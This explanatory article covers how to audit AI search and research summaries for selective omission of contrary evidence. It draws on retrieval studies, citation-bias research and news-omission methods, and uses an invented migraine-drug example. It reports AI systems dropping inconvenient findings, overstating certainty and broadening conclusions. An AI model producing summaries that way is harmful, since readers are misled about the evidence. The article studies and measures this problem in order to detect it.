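# Auditing AI summaries for selective omission of sources and evidence

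## What counts as selective omission in an AI summary?

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from longer sources, usually with citations so that readers can check it. These summaries appear above search results, in chatbots, and in "deep research" tools that search for several minutes and return a report. Google says its version, AI Overviews, reaches more than 2 billion users (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*).

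Most automated checks of AI summaries look for statements that the sources do not support, so a summary can pass all of these checks and still mislead. *SemanticCite* (2025), a paper on a citation-checking tool, lists among known citation errors dropping important qualifications and citing some results while ignoring contradictory ones. A summary can do both without containing a false sentence or an invented reference.

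Selective omission means leaving out relevant evidence more often when it counts against the summary's main claim than when it supports it. To find it, an auditor has to establish first that relevant evidence is missing, and then that the omissions favor that claim.

### Where evidence drops out

Most AI summaries that cite sources come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, reconstructed this process for ChatGPT's web search from the data the service streams to the browser. ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, gathers candidate pages, writes an answer and selects the pages to cite. These steps can overlap because the model may search again after retrieving early results.

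Both models cited few of the candidate pages they collected. GPT-5.5 Instant collected about 23 main candidate pages in an average run and cited 6.5. GPT-5.4 Thinking issued almost 12 queries per answer, collected about 74 main candidates and cited fewer than 8. The citation counts include some supporting pages that users never see listed, so users see even fewer sources than these counts suggest.

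A source may never enter this process. When users asked in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about 70% of runs, which leaves little chance of retrieving a finding available only in Chinese. Retrieval also depends partly on chance. When Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times, 44.5% of the candidate pages for GPT-5.5 Instant appeared in only one run.

Missing a single important source can seriously weaken an AI's answer. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had four AI agents search the medical literature to answer 65 clinical questions, each already addressed by a recent Cochrane review (a systematic survey of the trials on a treatment). Answers failed the grading 2.3% of the time when the agent had read the review and 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. A clear difference remained when Gumus compared runs on the same question, though harder questions could explain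 part of the overall gap.

Retrieving a source doesn't guarantee that an agent will read or use it. In one case from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), an agent had to name a particular mosque. Three of the four pages with the evidence appeared in its search results, but it opened a list of the world's largest mosques and gave the wrong name. An agent can also read the right pages and ignore them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of automated evaluators, calls this "evidence omission" and illustrates it with a doctored set of research notes. The original notes described a review and an experiment on how an enriched environment affects brain inflammation in mice. The doctored version reads quite naturally, but it omits both and includes a remark that the search mostly returned studies of ordinary ageing.

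Selective omission is an obvious risk when sources conflict. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 reports from each of two research systems. They found overlooked contradictions or too much reliance on particular sources in 10 reports from one system and 23 from the other. A language model made these judgments, and the category combines two faults, so the counts are only a rough indication of how often reports omit a contrary source.

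A summary can also cite a source but use little of it. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, scored how much each cited page shaped the answer, based on the number and position of references to the page and how much its wording overlapped with the answer's. Perplexity cited about 16 sources per question and ChatGPT about 7, but the average score was 0.06 for Perplexity's sources and 0.27 for ChatGPT's. Shared wording is a crude sign of influence, because a writer can rely on a page and paraphrase it thoroughly. Still, a long reference list is poor evidence that the answer reflects every source on it. Some sources may also be neglected more than others. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that answers substantially under-represented the negatively framed sources they cited.

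Finally, a summary can draw on a source's content but omit a contrary finding or a qualifier. A qualifier is a condition, limit or expression of doubt attached to a finding, such as "in adults only". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions that had become broader. For example, a result about a specific group could become a statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), a past-tense result could be put in the present tense, or a description could become a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least. Those models date from early 2025 or before.

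Gumus found a related problem in four agents tested in October 2026. In 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, the answer described the effect with more or less certainty than the evidence supported, usually more. Nearly all of these answers did state an acceptable certainty level somewhere, so a careful reader could have noticed the uncertainty. The agents did a little better on harms, but 11% to 21% of runs failed to report the review's harm result, or its second outcome if it had no harm result, in a form consistent with the review. All four agents ran on a single laptop, and stronger commercial systems may do better.

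### The kinds of omission that scientists describe

System traces show where evidence disappears, and people who know the sources well can describe how its absence affects an answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to question an AI system about papers they had written. The team used 68 question-and-answer pairs from two experts to build a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten other scientists then tested the schema. The system ran on a small, old model, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the kinds of error are more likely to carry over.

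The category of incomplete answers includes three major omissions relevant here. An ignored section is a whole relevant part of a paper that the answer leaves out, and an ignored paper is an entire omitted document that the question covered. A missed main point is harder to spot because the answer discusses the right material. In one example, a system was asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach and wrote about computational efficiency and complexity. It left out the paper's central limitation, that the number of data combinations grows exponentially.

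Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguished incompleteness from incorrectness, so they could classify an answer as "correct but incomplete". They also dropped "misleading" from their list of errors because they considered it a possible consequence of many different errors. One expert found ignored sections and papers especially worrying because only someone who had read the paper closely would know that anything was missing.

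However, the schema has no column for whom or what an omission favours. Leaving out the exponential growth makes the modelling approach look better. In another answer, about how engineers had tested some microphones, the system left out the calibration settings, which doesn't make anyone look better. Both answers count as incomplete, but only the first omission looks like a candidate for selective omission.

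### The migraine example

Suppose someone asks an AI system about a migraine drug, and the system draws on four studies that together contain 20 relevant facts. Of these, 12 are favourable (F) to the claim that the drug is safe and effective for migraine, and 8 are inconvenient (I) for it.

| Study | Favourable facts | Inconvenient facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Twelve-week placebo trial, occasional migraine | F1: two fewer migraine days a month than on placebo; F2: more patients halved their migraine days than on placebo; F3: benefit began in the first week; F4: fewer painkillers than on placebo | I1: trial excluded people with heart disease |
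| 2. Twenty-four-week placebo trial, chronic migraine | F5: fewer headache days than on placebo at week 12; F6: fewer missed workdays than on placebo; F7: better quality-of-life scores than on placebo | I2: no difference from placebo in headache days at week 24; I3: more patients quit over side effects than on placebo |
| 3. One-year safety follow-up | F8: no deaths; F9: most side effects mild; F10: liver tests stayed normal | I4: blood pressure rose in one patient in ten; I5: study had no comparison group |
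| 4. Largest placebo trial | F11: shorter attacks than on placebo; F12: less nausea during attacks than on placebo | I6: no fewer migraine days than on placebo; I7: more heart attacks than on placebo; I8: no fewer painkillers than on placebo |

Two systems each write a summary. Both open with the same main claim and follow it with nine further claims, each matching one fact in the table and citing the right study. Summary A reads:

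> The drug is an effective and safe treatment for migraine. In a 12-week trial, patients taking it had two fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo (F1), more of them halved their migraine days (F2), and they used fewer painkillers (F4). Patients with chronic migraine had fewer headache days than the placebo group at week 12 (F5) and missed fewer workdays (F6). During a year of follow-up nobody died (F8) and most side effects were mild (F9), although blood pressure rose in one patient in ten (I4). In the largest trial, attacks were shorter on the drug than on placebo (F11).

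Summary B reads:

> The drug is an effective and safe treatment for migraine. In a 12-week trial, patients taking it had two fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo (F1) and used fewer painkillers (F4). Patients with chronic migraine had fewer headache days than the placebo group at week 12 (F5), but the difference had disappeared by week 24 (I2), and more patients on the drug than on placebo quit because of side effects (I3). During a year of follow-up, most side effects were mild (F9) and liver tests stayed normal (F10). In the largest trial, patients on the drug had no fewer migraine days than patients on placebo (I6) and had more heart attacks (I7).

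The nine supporting claims in each summary all accurately reflect their sources, and each summary leaves out 11 of the 20 facts. Summary A leaves out 4 of the 12 favourable facts and 7 of the 8 inconvenient ones, while Summary B leaves out 7 favourable facts and 4 inconvenient ones. Summary B therefore gives readers good reason to doubt its opening sentence, but Summary A gives them almost none, even though it cites the trial in which the drug failed to reduce migraine days.

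The list of facts should cover the source pool, meaning every relevant source the summary could have used, whether or not it cited them. The example begins with the four studies that both systems found, but if there were a fifth trial that neither search found, its facts would belong on the list too.

### Why omission alone is not bias

Every summary leaves things out, and some omissions are not faults. To identify omissions in AI summaries of hospital records, *OmitEHR* (2026) judges separately whether a piece of information belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. It estimates what belongs by learning from summaries that clinicians wrote. This is a sensible way to avoid penalising a system for skipping trivia, but it could miss selective omissions. If clinicians habitually left out a certain kind of bad news, the method would learn that such news does not belong.

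Neither judgment concerns direction. A system that dropped relevant facts at random would produce poor summaries without favouring any conclusion. For selective omission, the losses have to fall more heavily on inconvenient evidence, as they do in summary A. (Whether a pattern in real summaries is too lopsided to be chance is a matter for statistical tests.)

Inconvenient evidence is a fact or source that would lower a reasonable reader's confidence in the summary's main claim, so what counts as inconvenient depends on that claim. If the summaries had opened with "The drug is dangerous", the absence of deaths (F8) would be inconvenient and the heart attacks (I7) would support the claim. An auditor needs to write down the main claim before sorting any facts, or the sorting will become inconsistent.

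Readers may also disagree about which omissions matter. Nobody would dispute that the heart attacks do, but some readers would not care about the missing comparison group (I5) in a study not designed to measure benefit. A plain count also gives a heart attack the same weight as nausea, so Summary A would score worse if the facts were weighted by importance.

The definition does not mention motive, and an auditor does not need to show one. Ordinary features of a system could be enough to bias its output. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to cite pages that ranked higher in its results and came with longer text snippets. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 16.9% of cited snippets were at least 500 characters long, compared with 1.9% of uncited ones. These are correlations, and the study did not examine whether sources agreed with the answer. But if the contrary findings on a topic appeared in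 brief notices far down the results, such a tendency would filter them out without anyone intending it.

The writing stage may introduce its own bias. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports a survey in which ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified generalisations for reporting science, while human respondents clearly disfavoured them. The paper suggests that language models may overrate the credibility of such statements, and notes that the models lack the motivations that make some people doubt science. Whatever the cause, the reader of summary A is missing the same seven facts. An accusation of deliberate deception would need evidence about the people who built the system, which comparing texts cannot provide.

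### Atomic facts and entailment

To count what a summary contains and lacks, auditors split both the sources and the summary into atomic facts, which are statements that each make one checkable point, and then compare them. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,583 AI Overviews this way. The model broke up compound sentences, replaced pronouns with names so that each claim could be understood on its own, and removed duplicates.

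Splitting an overview into claims takes judgment. One resulting claim, that Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, received the verdict "incorrect" because the cited pages describe a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. But the claim makes two points, and only the one about the orbit is wrong. The tool is meant for studying omission, but its main weakness was that it missed facts itself. When two annotators checked the claims from 100 overviews, they found 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but 273 facts that the model had failed to extract.

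Auditors compare the pieces using entailment. One text entails another if the first being true makes the second true. Many metrics estimate this with a model. The direction of the test depends on what the auditor is checking. To check a claim in a summary, the auditor tests whether the source entails it. Study 4 entails that attacks were shorter on the drug, so that claim in summary A passes. To check for an omission, the auditor tests whether the summary entails a given source fact. Summary A does not entail that patients in the largest trial had no fewer migraine days on the drug than on placebo, so I6 is missing.

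Omissions are harder to check for than unsupported claims because an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). An auditor can check claims by working down the summary line by line, but finding omissions requires a reference fact list, a list of relevant atomic facts drawn from the sources, and someone has to decide which facts to include. Faithfulness, the share of a summary's claims that its sources support, is measured without such a list, so it cannot detect omissions.

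### Two confusing uses of "omission"

A search for "omission bias" in AI will turn up work on a psychological concept unrelated to missing evidence, the tendency to judge harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action. Experiments on it go back to the early 1990s. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, test language models for it with paired stories. In one story, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if asked. In the other, the friend will do so unless stopped. If a model recommends doing nothing in both, the deer is put down only in the second, which points to a preference for inaction itself.

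The other confusion, which is more likely to mislead an auditor, comes from Xu and colleagues' use of "omitted" for a claim that none of the cited pages addresses. One example is the claim that tickets for the Coachella festival are available on a site called AXS, which no cited page mentions. By this measure, 7.0% of 98,020 claims were "omitted". These claims appear in the summary but not in the cited pages, which is the reverse of selective omission. A summary could have no "omitted" claims in this sense and still leave out every inconvenient fact in the source pool.

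## How does scientific citation hide contrary evidence?

Scientists were leaving inconvenient evidence out of their papers long before language models existed, and researchers have developed ways to measure this since the 1980s. Most of these methods start from a single claim. Researchers collect the papers that discuss it, record which ones cite which, and check whether papers that support the claim are cited more often than papers that count against it.

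*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines how papers cited a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease that slowly disables patients. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres.

### Mapping the claim

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for English-language articles that might mention β amyloid or its precursors together with muscle disease. The search returned 766 papers, and 242 of them discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He extracted every statement about the claim from these 242 papers, along with every citation attached to those statements, which gave 675 citations from one paper to another. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

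He then sorted the papers by type. Some reported primary data, meaning experiments on patients' muscle that bear directly on the claim, while others were reviews or experiments on animals and cell cultures. He also classed each citation as supportive (636), neutral (18) or critical (21) based on the citing statement, so a citation can count as supportive even if the cited paper contains contrary data.

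Greenberg calculated which papers had the most "authority" from citation links alone, much as search engines rank web pages. All of the top ten endorsed the claim, but only four contained primary data on it, and those four came from one laboratory.

### Bias, amplification, invention and diversion

Greenberg defines citation bias as systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers supported the claim, but six others reported primary data that weakened or contradicted it. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data, and the six critical papers received 6%.

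Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so loyalty to a particular laboratory doesn't explain the neglect. The laboratory's researchers never cited one of these two papers again, although they cited other primary data papers on β amyloid 104 times.

The imbalance was even greater in 17 papers that used animals or cell cultures as models of the disease. These experiments make sense as models only if patients' muscle overproduces the same molecules. Of the papers' 32 citations to primary data, 31 went to the four supportive papers and one to a critical paper.

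Amplification means spreading a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations between papers. If A cites B and B cites C, the paths are A to B, B to C, and A to B to C. By 2007 the network held 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones, and a single review lay on 63% of all paths. Path counts multiply quickly as a network grows, so the citation counts, 636 supportive and 21 critical, are a more conservative measure of the imbalance.

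Invention covers several ways citation can make a claim look like fact. In one, which Greenberg calls transmutation, a hypothesis comes to be stated as fact as authors repeat it. One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that they come before other damage. In another, the dead-end citation, the cited paper doesn't address the point. That was true of 9 of the 37 citations given for the idea that β amyloid comes first. Some authors also presented brief abstracts as if they were full papers.

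Citation diversion means citing a paper's content but changing its meaning. Greenberg's main example is a study that found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Greenberg says that whether the data confirm the claim is "perhaps open to interpretation", but that the later papers at least exaggerated the data.

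Of these distortions, diversion is the most similar to selective omission in an AI summary. In both, the source is real and appears in the reference list, but readers don't learn what it found against the claim. Diversion misdescribes the source, but a summary can leave out the contrary finding without misdescribing anything. Summary A in the migraine example would be diversion if it said that the largest trial confirmed the drug's effectiveness. Instead, it says only that attacks were shorter on the drug, which is true, and leaves out that patients had no fewer migraine days.

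### What the missing citations changed

To test whether citation bias could account for the claim's authority, Greenberg simulated the citation network without that bias. Wherever a paper had made a supportive statement, he added citations to critical papers with equivalent content that were available at the time. When he recalculated authority, five of the six neglected papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones. This result follows partly from the method, because adding links to a paper raises its score in a link-based ranking. The simulation can't show that researchers would have changed their minds if they had seen the critical papers more often.

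Many of them may not have known about these papers. Greenberg points out that no review article mentioned the critical data, so anyone who relied on reviews would have missed them. People also forget evidence that doesn't fit. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, recalls giving talks on the genetics of children's language problems that cited three twin studies but, for a year or two, left out another with very different findings. Bishop had collaborated with the researchers who ran it and knew the results well, but noticed the omission only when writing a review.

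Fergusson's editorial *Inappropriate referencing in research* (2009) accompanied Greenberg's paper, and readers' published responses mostly extended its argument. One reader proposed an organisation to carry out systematic reviews of basic research. Another thought it naive to ask for longer critical literature reviews in grant applications, because applications are getting shorter and applicants usually cater to reviewers' biases. An obstetrician complained that a British guideline on caesarean sections listed possible harms of delayed cord clamping but cited a review that found no evidence for two of them. He also admitted misnumbering references in his own earlier letter on the subject. None of these readers defended the amyloid claim or challenged Greenberg's counts.

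There are still reasons to be cautious about Greenberg's analysis. He was a party to the dispute, and his review of the disease, *Inclusion Body Myositis* (2009), set out weaknesses in the amyloid theory. Counting citations requires little personal judgment, but deciding which papers weaken a claim requires more. He also did not test whether the claim was true. A decade later, *[18F]Florbetapir positron emission tomography*, a paper on detecting amyloid in muscle with scans, noted that several sets of diagnostic criteria for the disease still included amyloid. It described amyloid as a highly specific sign, though often absent. Authors can cite the evidence for a claim unfairly even if the claim turns out to be partly right.

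### Choosing a fair comparison

A lopsided reference list may reflect a lopsided literature. If nine out of ten trials favour a drug, a fair review will cite mostly favourable trials. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche (2021) describes a method that accounts for this, which he first used in 1987 on trials of arthritis drugs. For each trial report, he compared the share of its references that favoured the new drug with the share among all similar trials published more than two years earlier. The references leaned towards the new drug in 44 reports, against it in 22 and neither way in 10.

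Comparing how often supportive and unsupportive trials are cited can also mislead if the evidence changes over time. Gøtzsche cites a study of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely as supportive ones to be cited. All seven pre-1980 trials in adults were supportive, but six of the seven later ones were not, so the reviewers may just have preferred recent trials.

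Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, examined how reviews cited four randomised trials from the 1960s, which tested whether changing the fat in people's diets helped after a heart attack. One trial, in Oslo, supported the diet, and the other three did not. No comparable trial with full results appeared before 1984, so every reviewer from 1969 onwards had the same four to draw on. Leng classified 62 reviews by how they judged this evidence, then calculated how many of the possible citations each group had made. A group of 28 reviews, for example, could make 112 citations to the four trials.

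| Reviews' view of the diet | Number of reviews | Possible citations made | Cited only the Oslo trial | Cited all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 33% | 23 | 1 |
| Neutral | 17 | 68% | 1 | 6 |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 56% | 3 | 2 |

Most supportive reviews cited none of the contrary trials, but the overall totals mostly hide this. Across all 62 reviews, the Oslo trial received 57 citations and the other three received 64 between them, which might look balanced. The omission becomes clear only when the reviews are grouped by their conclusions. Leng could not tell whether the reviewers had formed their opinions first or had read only part of the evidence, and he warns against using the result in current arguments about dietary fat.

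Preferences unrelated to a study's findings can also skew citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) examined 36 articles on whether indoor pools contribute to childhood asthma. The articles contained 191 of the 570 possible citations to one another. Articles whose authors concluded that pools and asthma were linked had 1.8 times the odds of being cited, after adjustment for article type, but this result was not robust. The odds of citation were about five times higher when the two articles shared an author, and almost six times higher for the largest studies than for the smallest.

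In the same study, articles with negative results had presented 40% of those results as positive, while no article had presented a positive result as negative. An auditor who sorted these articles by the conclusions in their abstracts would therefore have filed some negative results as favourable evidence.

### Following claims back to their data

Citation networks can also reveal claims with little supporting evidence. Policy documents and scientific papers often state that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced these two figures through 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support provided original data. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't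 contain the figure. For instance, at least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

Puy and colleagues also looked for Greenberg's transmutation. In 9% of paths, a hedged figure such as "40–45%" or "up to 40%" became a firm one, and in about 8% a firm figure became uncertain. Careless citation thus changed the strength of the claim in roughly one path in seven, weakening it almost as often as strengthening it. When they recalculated the figures from available data, they got 18–50% for crops (using wheat and maize) and 45–90% for water, so the familiar numbers are possible but far less certain than they sound.

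A citation network can also show that authors have copied references from one another. Treasure (2014), in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, describes a network built from 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The one small study that compared patients with and without the operation, and questioned its benefit, received two citations. A 1944 lecture containing a barely relevant case report received 14. The lecture's title gives no hint of the subject and a literature search would not find it, so Treasure concludes that authors must have passed the reference along. Treasure, a surgeon, had already questioned the operation in print, but this inference is hard to dispute.

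### How common the problems are

*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without. Articles whose authors explicitly said they had found support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many. The evidence for bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

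Gøtzsche found that this review had itself missed his 1987 paper and a later one from his group, even though one of its search terms retrieves both. Citation bias isn't universal, though. *Citation bias in comparative psychology* (2026) found no clear sign of it in research on how animals understand the physical world.

Errors in describing the cited source are also common. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references against the claims they were supposed to support. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% contained major errors, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate varied widely between studies but has not improved since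 the 1980s.

These figures show that human authors are an imperfect standard for AI systems, but they measure only the accuracy of the references that authors included. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the 46 studies measured how often a needed reference was missing. Summary A would have an error rate of zero if only its included references were checked.

### Applying the methods to AI summaries

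Auditors of AI summaries can borrow methods from this work. They can class each citation in a chatbot's answer, as in a journal article, by whether the sentence it supports helps or hurts the main claim. They can also use Leng's comparison of the citations made with those that were possible, but this requires many summaries, because one answer with four references is too small a sample to reveal a pattern. Tracing claims to primary data is worthwhile too, since an AI system that relies on a review will omit whatever the reviewer left out.

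Other parts of the method transfer less easily. Greenberg and Leng each chose a narrow claim with a literature they could collect almost completely. People's questions to chatbots rarely have such a clearly bounded literature, and the auditor has to build the source pool before calculating any rate. The work is also slow. Greenberg's software could find the authorities and measure amplification, but identifying primary data and invented facts required careful reading. Puy and colleagues collected thousands of documents but still could not access those at the end of 11% of the citation paths.

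The most serious limitation is that citation counts treat each source as a unit. Both migraine summaries cite all four studies, so neither shows any citation bias by this measure. Classifying their sentences does separate them, since summary A has eight favourable sentences and one inconvenient one, while summary B has five and four. But a fair summary of an excellent drug could also split eight to one. To tell whether summary A is fair, an auditor has to read the studies and list what they found, including the heart attacks in study 4 that summary A never mentions.

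## How do news researchers measure what a report leaves out?

News researchers have tried for decades to measure omission, mostly to settle arguments about political bias. They rarely have reference lists to work from, because news articles typically contain no citations, as Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023) note in *What's in the News?*. Reporters often build articles from agency reports and press releases, and readers can't see what the reporters left out.

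### Selection and salience

Much of this research draws on Entman's article *Framing* (1993), which describes how a text can promote one view of its subject. Entman's definition is that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a Willamette University page that quotes the definition, adds that frames define problems, diagnose causes and make moral judgments.

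Selection determines whether a fact appears, and salience determines how much readers notice it. Summary B in the migraine example reports the heart attacks, but only in the last few words of a paragraph that opens by calling the drug safe. A count of atomic facts would treat the heart attacks as fully covered.

D'Alessio and Allen (2000) distinguished three ways election news can favour a party. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for stories from one party, coverage bias is an imbalance in the amount of coverage, and statement bias is an imbalance in how favourable the coverage is. In an AI summary, omitting a contrary trial is a gatekeeping problem, and giving it only half a sentence is a coverage problem.

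D'Alessio and Allen combined 59 studies of presidential campaigns since 1948. They found no significant bias in newspapers as a whole and almost none in news magazines. Television news showed small coverage and statement biases, which they thought were probably insubstantial. An industry average can hide bias at individual outlets, though, because outlets that lean in opposite directions cancel each other out.

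### The unobserved population

Gatekeeping bias is especially hard to measure because researchers can see what journalists published but usually not what they rejected. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* gives an example from the 2008 US election. A research centre counted statements about the two candidates in television news and found that 72% of those about Barack Obama were negative, compared with 57% for John McCain. This could mean that journalists were harder on Obama, or that he had a bad few weeks. Researchers can't tell which from the count without a record of what else journalists could have reported.

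Tim Groeling, a political scientist, calls this the problem of the "unobserved population", and he found a case where that population is on record. ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News ran their own polls on presidential approval, so Groeling could compare each network's poll results with those it broadcast on its evening news between January 1997 and February 2008.

CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, but 33% more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox News's *Special Report* leaned the other way. It was 67% less likely to report a rise than a drop for Clinton, and 36% more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush. ABC and NBC leaned the same way as CBS, though the statistical significance varied. The Fox result was significant in the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three models.

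A general taste for bad news can't explain this pattern, because it would favour coverage of falls in approval for both presidents. Another scholar says in the same article that journalists tend to converge on one version of a story, but that wouldn't explain why CBS and Fox diverged. The main limitation is that approval polls are much easier to sort into good and bad news than most stories, because each result is a number and a rise is plainly good for the president.

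*Fair and Balanced?*, a paper on quantifying media bias, describes two other studies that started from a partly known population of possible stories. Baum and Groeling (2008) tracked which stories from Reuters and the Associated Press other outlets published. Puglisi and Snyder (2011) searched for coverage of political scandals and found that it varied with the candidates an outlet endorsed. Both populations are incomplete, because news agencies have already chosen what to report and a list of scandals can't include those that nobody uncovered.

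### What filtered news does to beliefs

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid some Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. They were interested in "partisan coverage filtering", in which outlets selectively report information that favours their own side. Their experiment gives some idea of how much this affects an audience.

The researchers used television viewing data to find regular Fox viewers and recruited 763 who were willing to watch another network for at least an hour a week. These viewers watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of them were offered $15 an hour to watch CNN and the other 459 were not. The researchers assigned the offers at random and used regular quizzes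 to check that the paid group was watching. That group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020.

That month, CNN concentrated on COVID-19 and election integrity, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. In Lempinen (2022), *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, Broockman says that Fox gave viewers essentially no information about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries.

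The paid group's beliefs changed on several of these topics. The First Amendment Coalition lists three of the effects:

| Belief or attitude | Change in the paid group |
|---|---|
| Long COVID is a problem | 5 percentage points more likely |
| Support for voting by mail | 7 points more likely |
| Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot | 10 points less likely |

The paid group also rated Donald Trump and other Republican politicians less favourably, and became more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. But Lempinen reports that these viewers remained conservative. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and they did not come to trust Biden more. Two months after the experiment ended, they had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions.

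Because viewers were randomly assigned to switch channels, the switch very probably caused these changes. It is less clear how much of the effect came from omission, because the viewers who switched got CNN's tone and its own omissions along with the facts that Fox had left out. Reading a single AI summary is also much less exposure than watching a month of evening television, so the percentages don't transfer. Still, the viewers evidently hadn't learned some of this information elsewhere, although it was easy to find.

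### Comparing reports of the same event

Researchers seldom have anything like Groeling's polls. Instead, they can build a list of what an outlet might have reported from what other outlets did report. The basic method has four steps:

1. Group articles about the same event, using their dates and the similarity of their wording.
2. Split the articles into statements and match those that make the same point.
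3. Decide which statements are important. The simplest rule is to count as important anything that several outlets report.
4. Check each article for the important statements and flag any that are missing.

Suppose five newspapers report on study 4 in the migraine example, and four of them mention the heart attacks. The method flags the fifth.

The weak point is the third step, which treats agreement among outlets as a sign of importance. If none of the five papers mentions the heart attacks, the method won't detect the omission. This could easily happen, since journalists often copy one another or rely on the same press release, so five articles may reflect only one person's reading of the trial.

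Exclusive reports cause the opposite problem. If one newspaper discovers that the manufacturer delayed publishing the trial, researchers using a rule based on agreement will ignore the discovery because only one outlet has it. If they instead count every important statement, however rare, they will fault the other four newspapers for omitting something they had no way of knowing.

Zhukova and colleagues propose using publication times to address part of this problem. Their system would trace which paragraphs each article took from earlier ones, then identify which parts of those earlier articles the later article left out. An article would then not be faulted for missing a story that appeared after it. The proposal is only a concept and doesn't include a test of how well it works.

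*Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (Lin, Li and Wong, 2023) defines an omission as a lack of content about a stakeholder, such as an official or a group of citizens, who appears in other articles on the same event. Annotators applied this definition to 100 sets of three articles about COVID-19 from outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. They marked 1,569 of 5,012 sentences as omissions, which in practice means that another article in the set should have included similar content.

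The paper describes omission as ignoring information that tends to disprove an article's claims, but the stakeholder rule doesn't test for that. One set of articles concerns a cheerful children's song about emergency hospitals. The annotators judged that one article framed the song positively, and marked it down for leaving out the composer's response to critics. That response defended the song, so including it would have made the article even more favourable.

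### A detector for cherry-picking

In *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024) replaced the counting rule with a model that estimates importance. They described their work as the first computational method for detecting cherry-picking in text.

Researchers collected articles that 41 outlets had published between December 2019 and January 2021, and selected 82 controversial events, including the attack on the US Capitol. Ten annotators from a university laboratory read an article about each event from a source with little bias, such as Reuters. They then rated groups of similar sentences from the other coverage as very important, kind of important or not very important. The researchers discarded examples with fewer than three raters or less than 75% agreement. This left 3,346 examples, of which 65% were rated very important.

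The researchers then trained language models to predict the ratings. A small model called BERT, given only the sentence, was right 62% of the time, about what it would have scored by rating every sentence very important. With 100 words from another article about the event, it was right 85% of the time. The best model, Longformer-large, reached 90% accuracy with 500 words of context. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.887.

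LexRank, a summarising program that ranks sentences by how closely they resemble others, did worse than the trained models. Jaradat and colleagues attribute this mainly to its reliance on repetition, since a crucial piece of evidence may appear in only a few articles. This is a good reason to distrust the simple counting rule.

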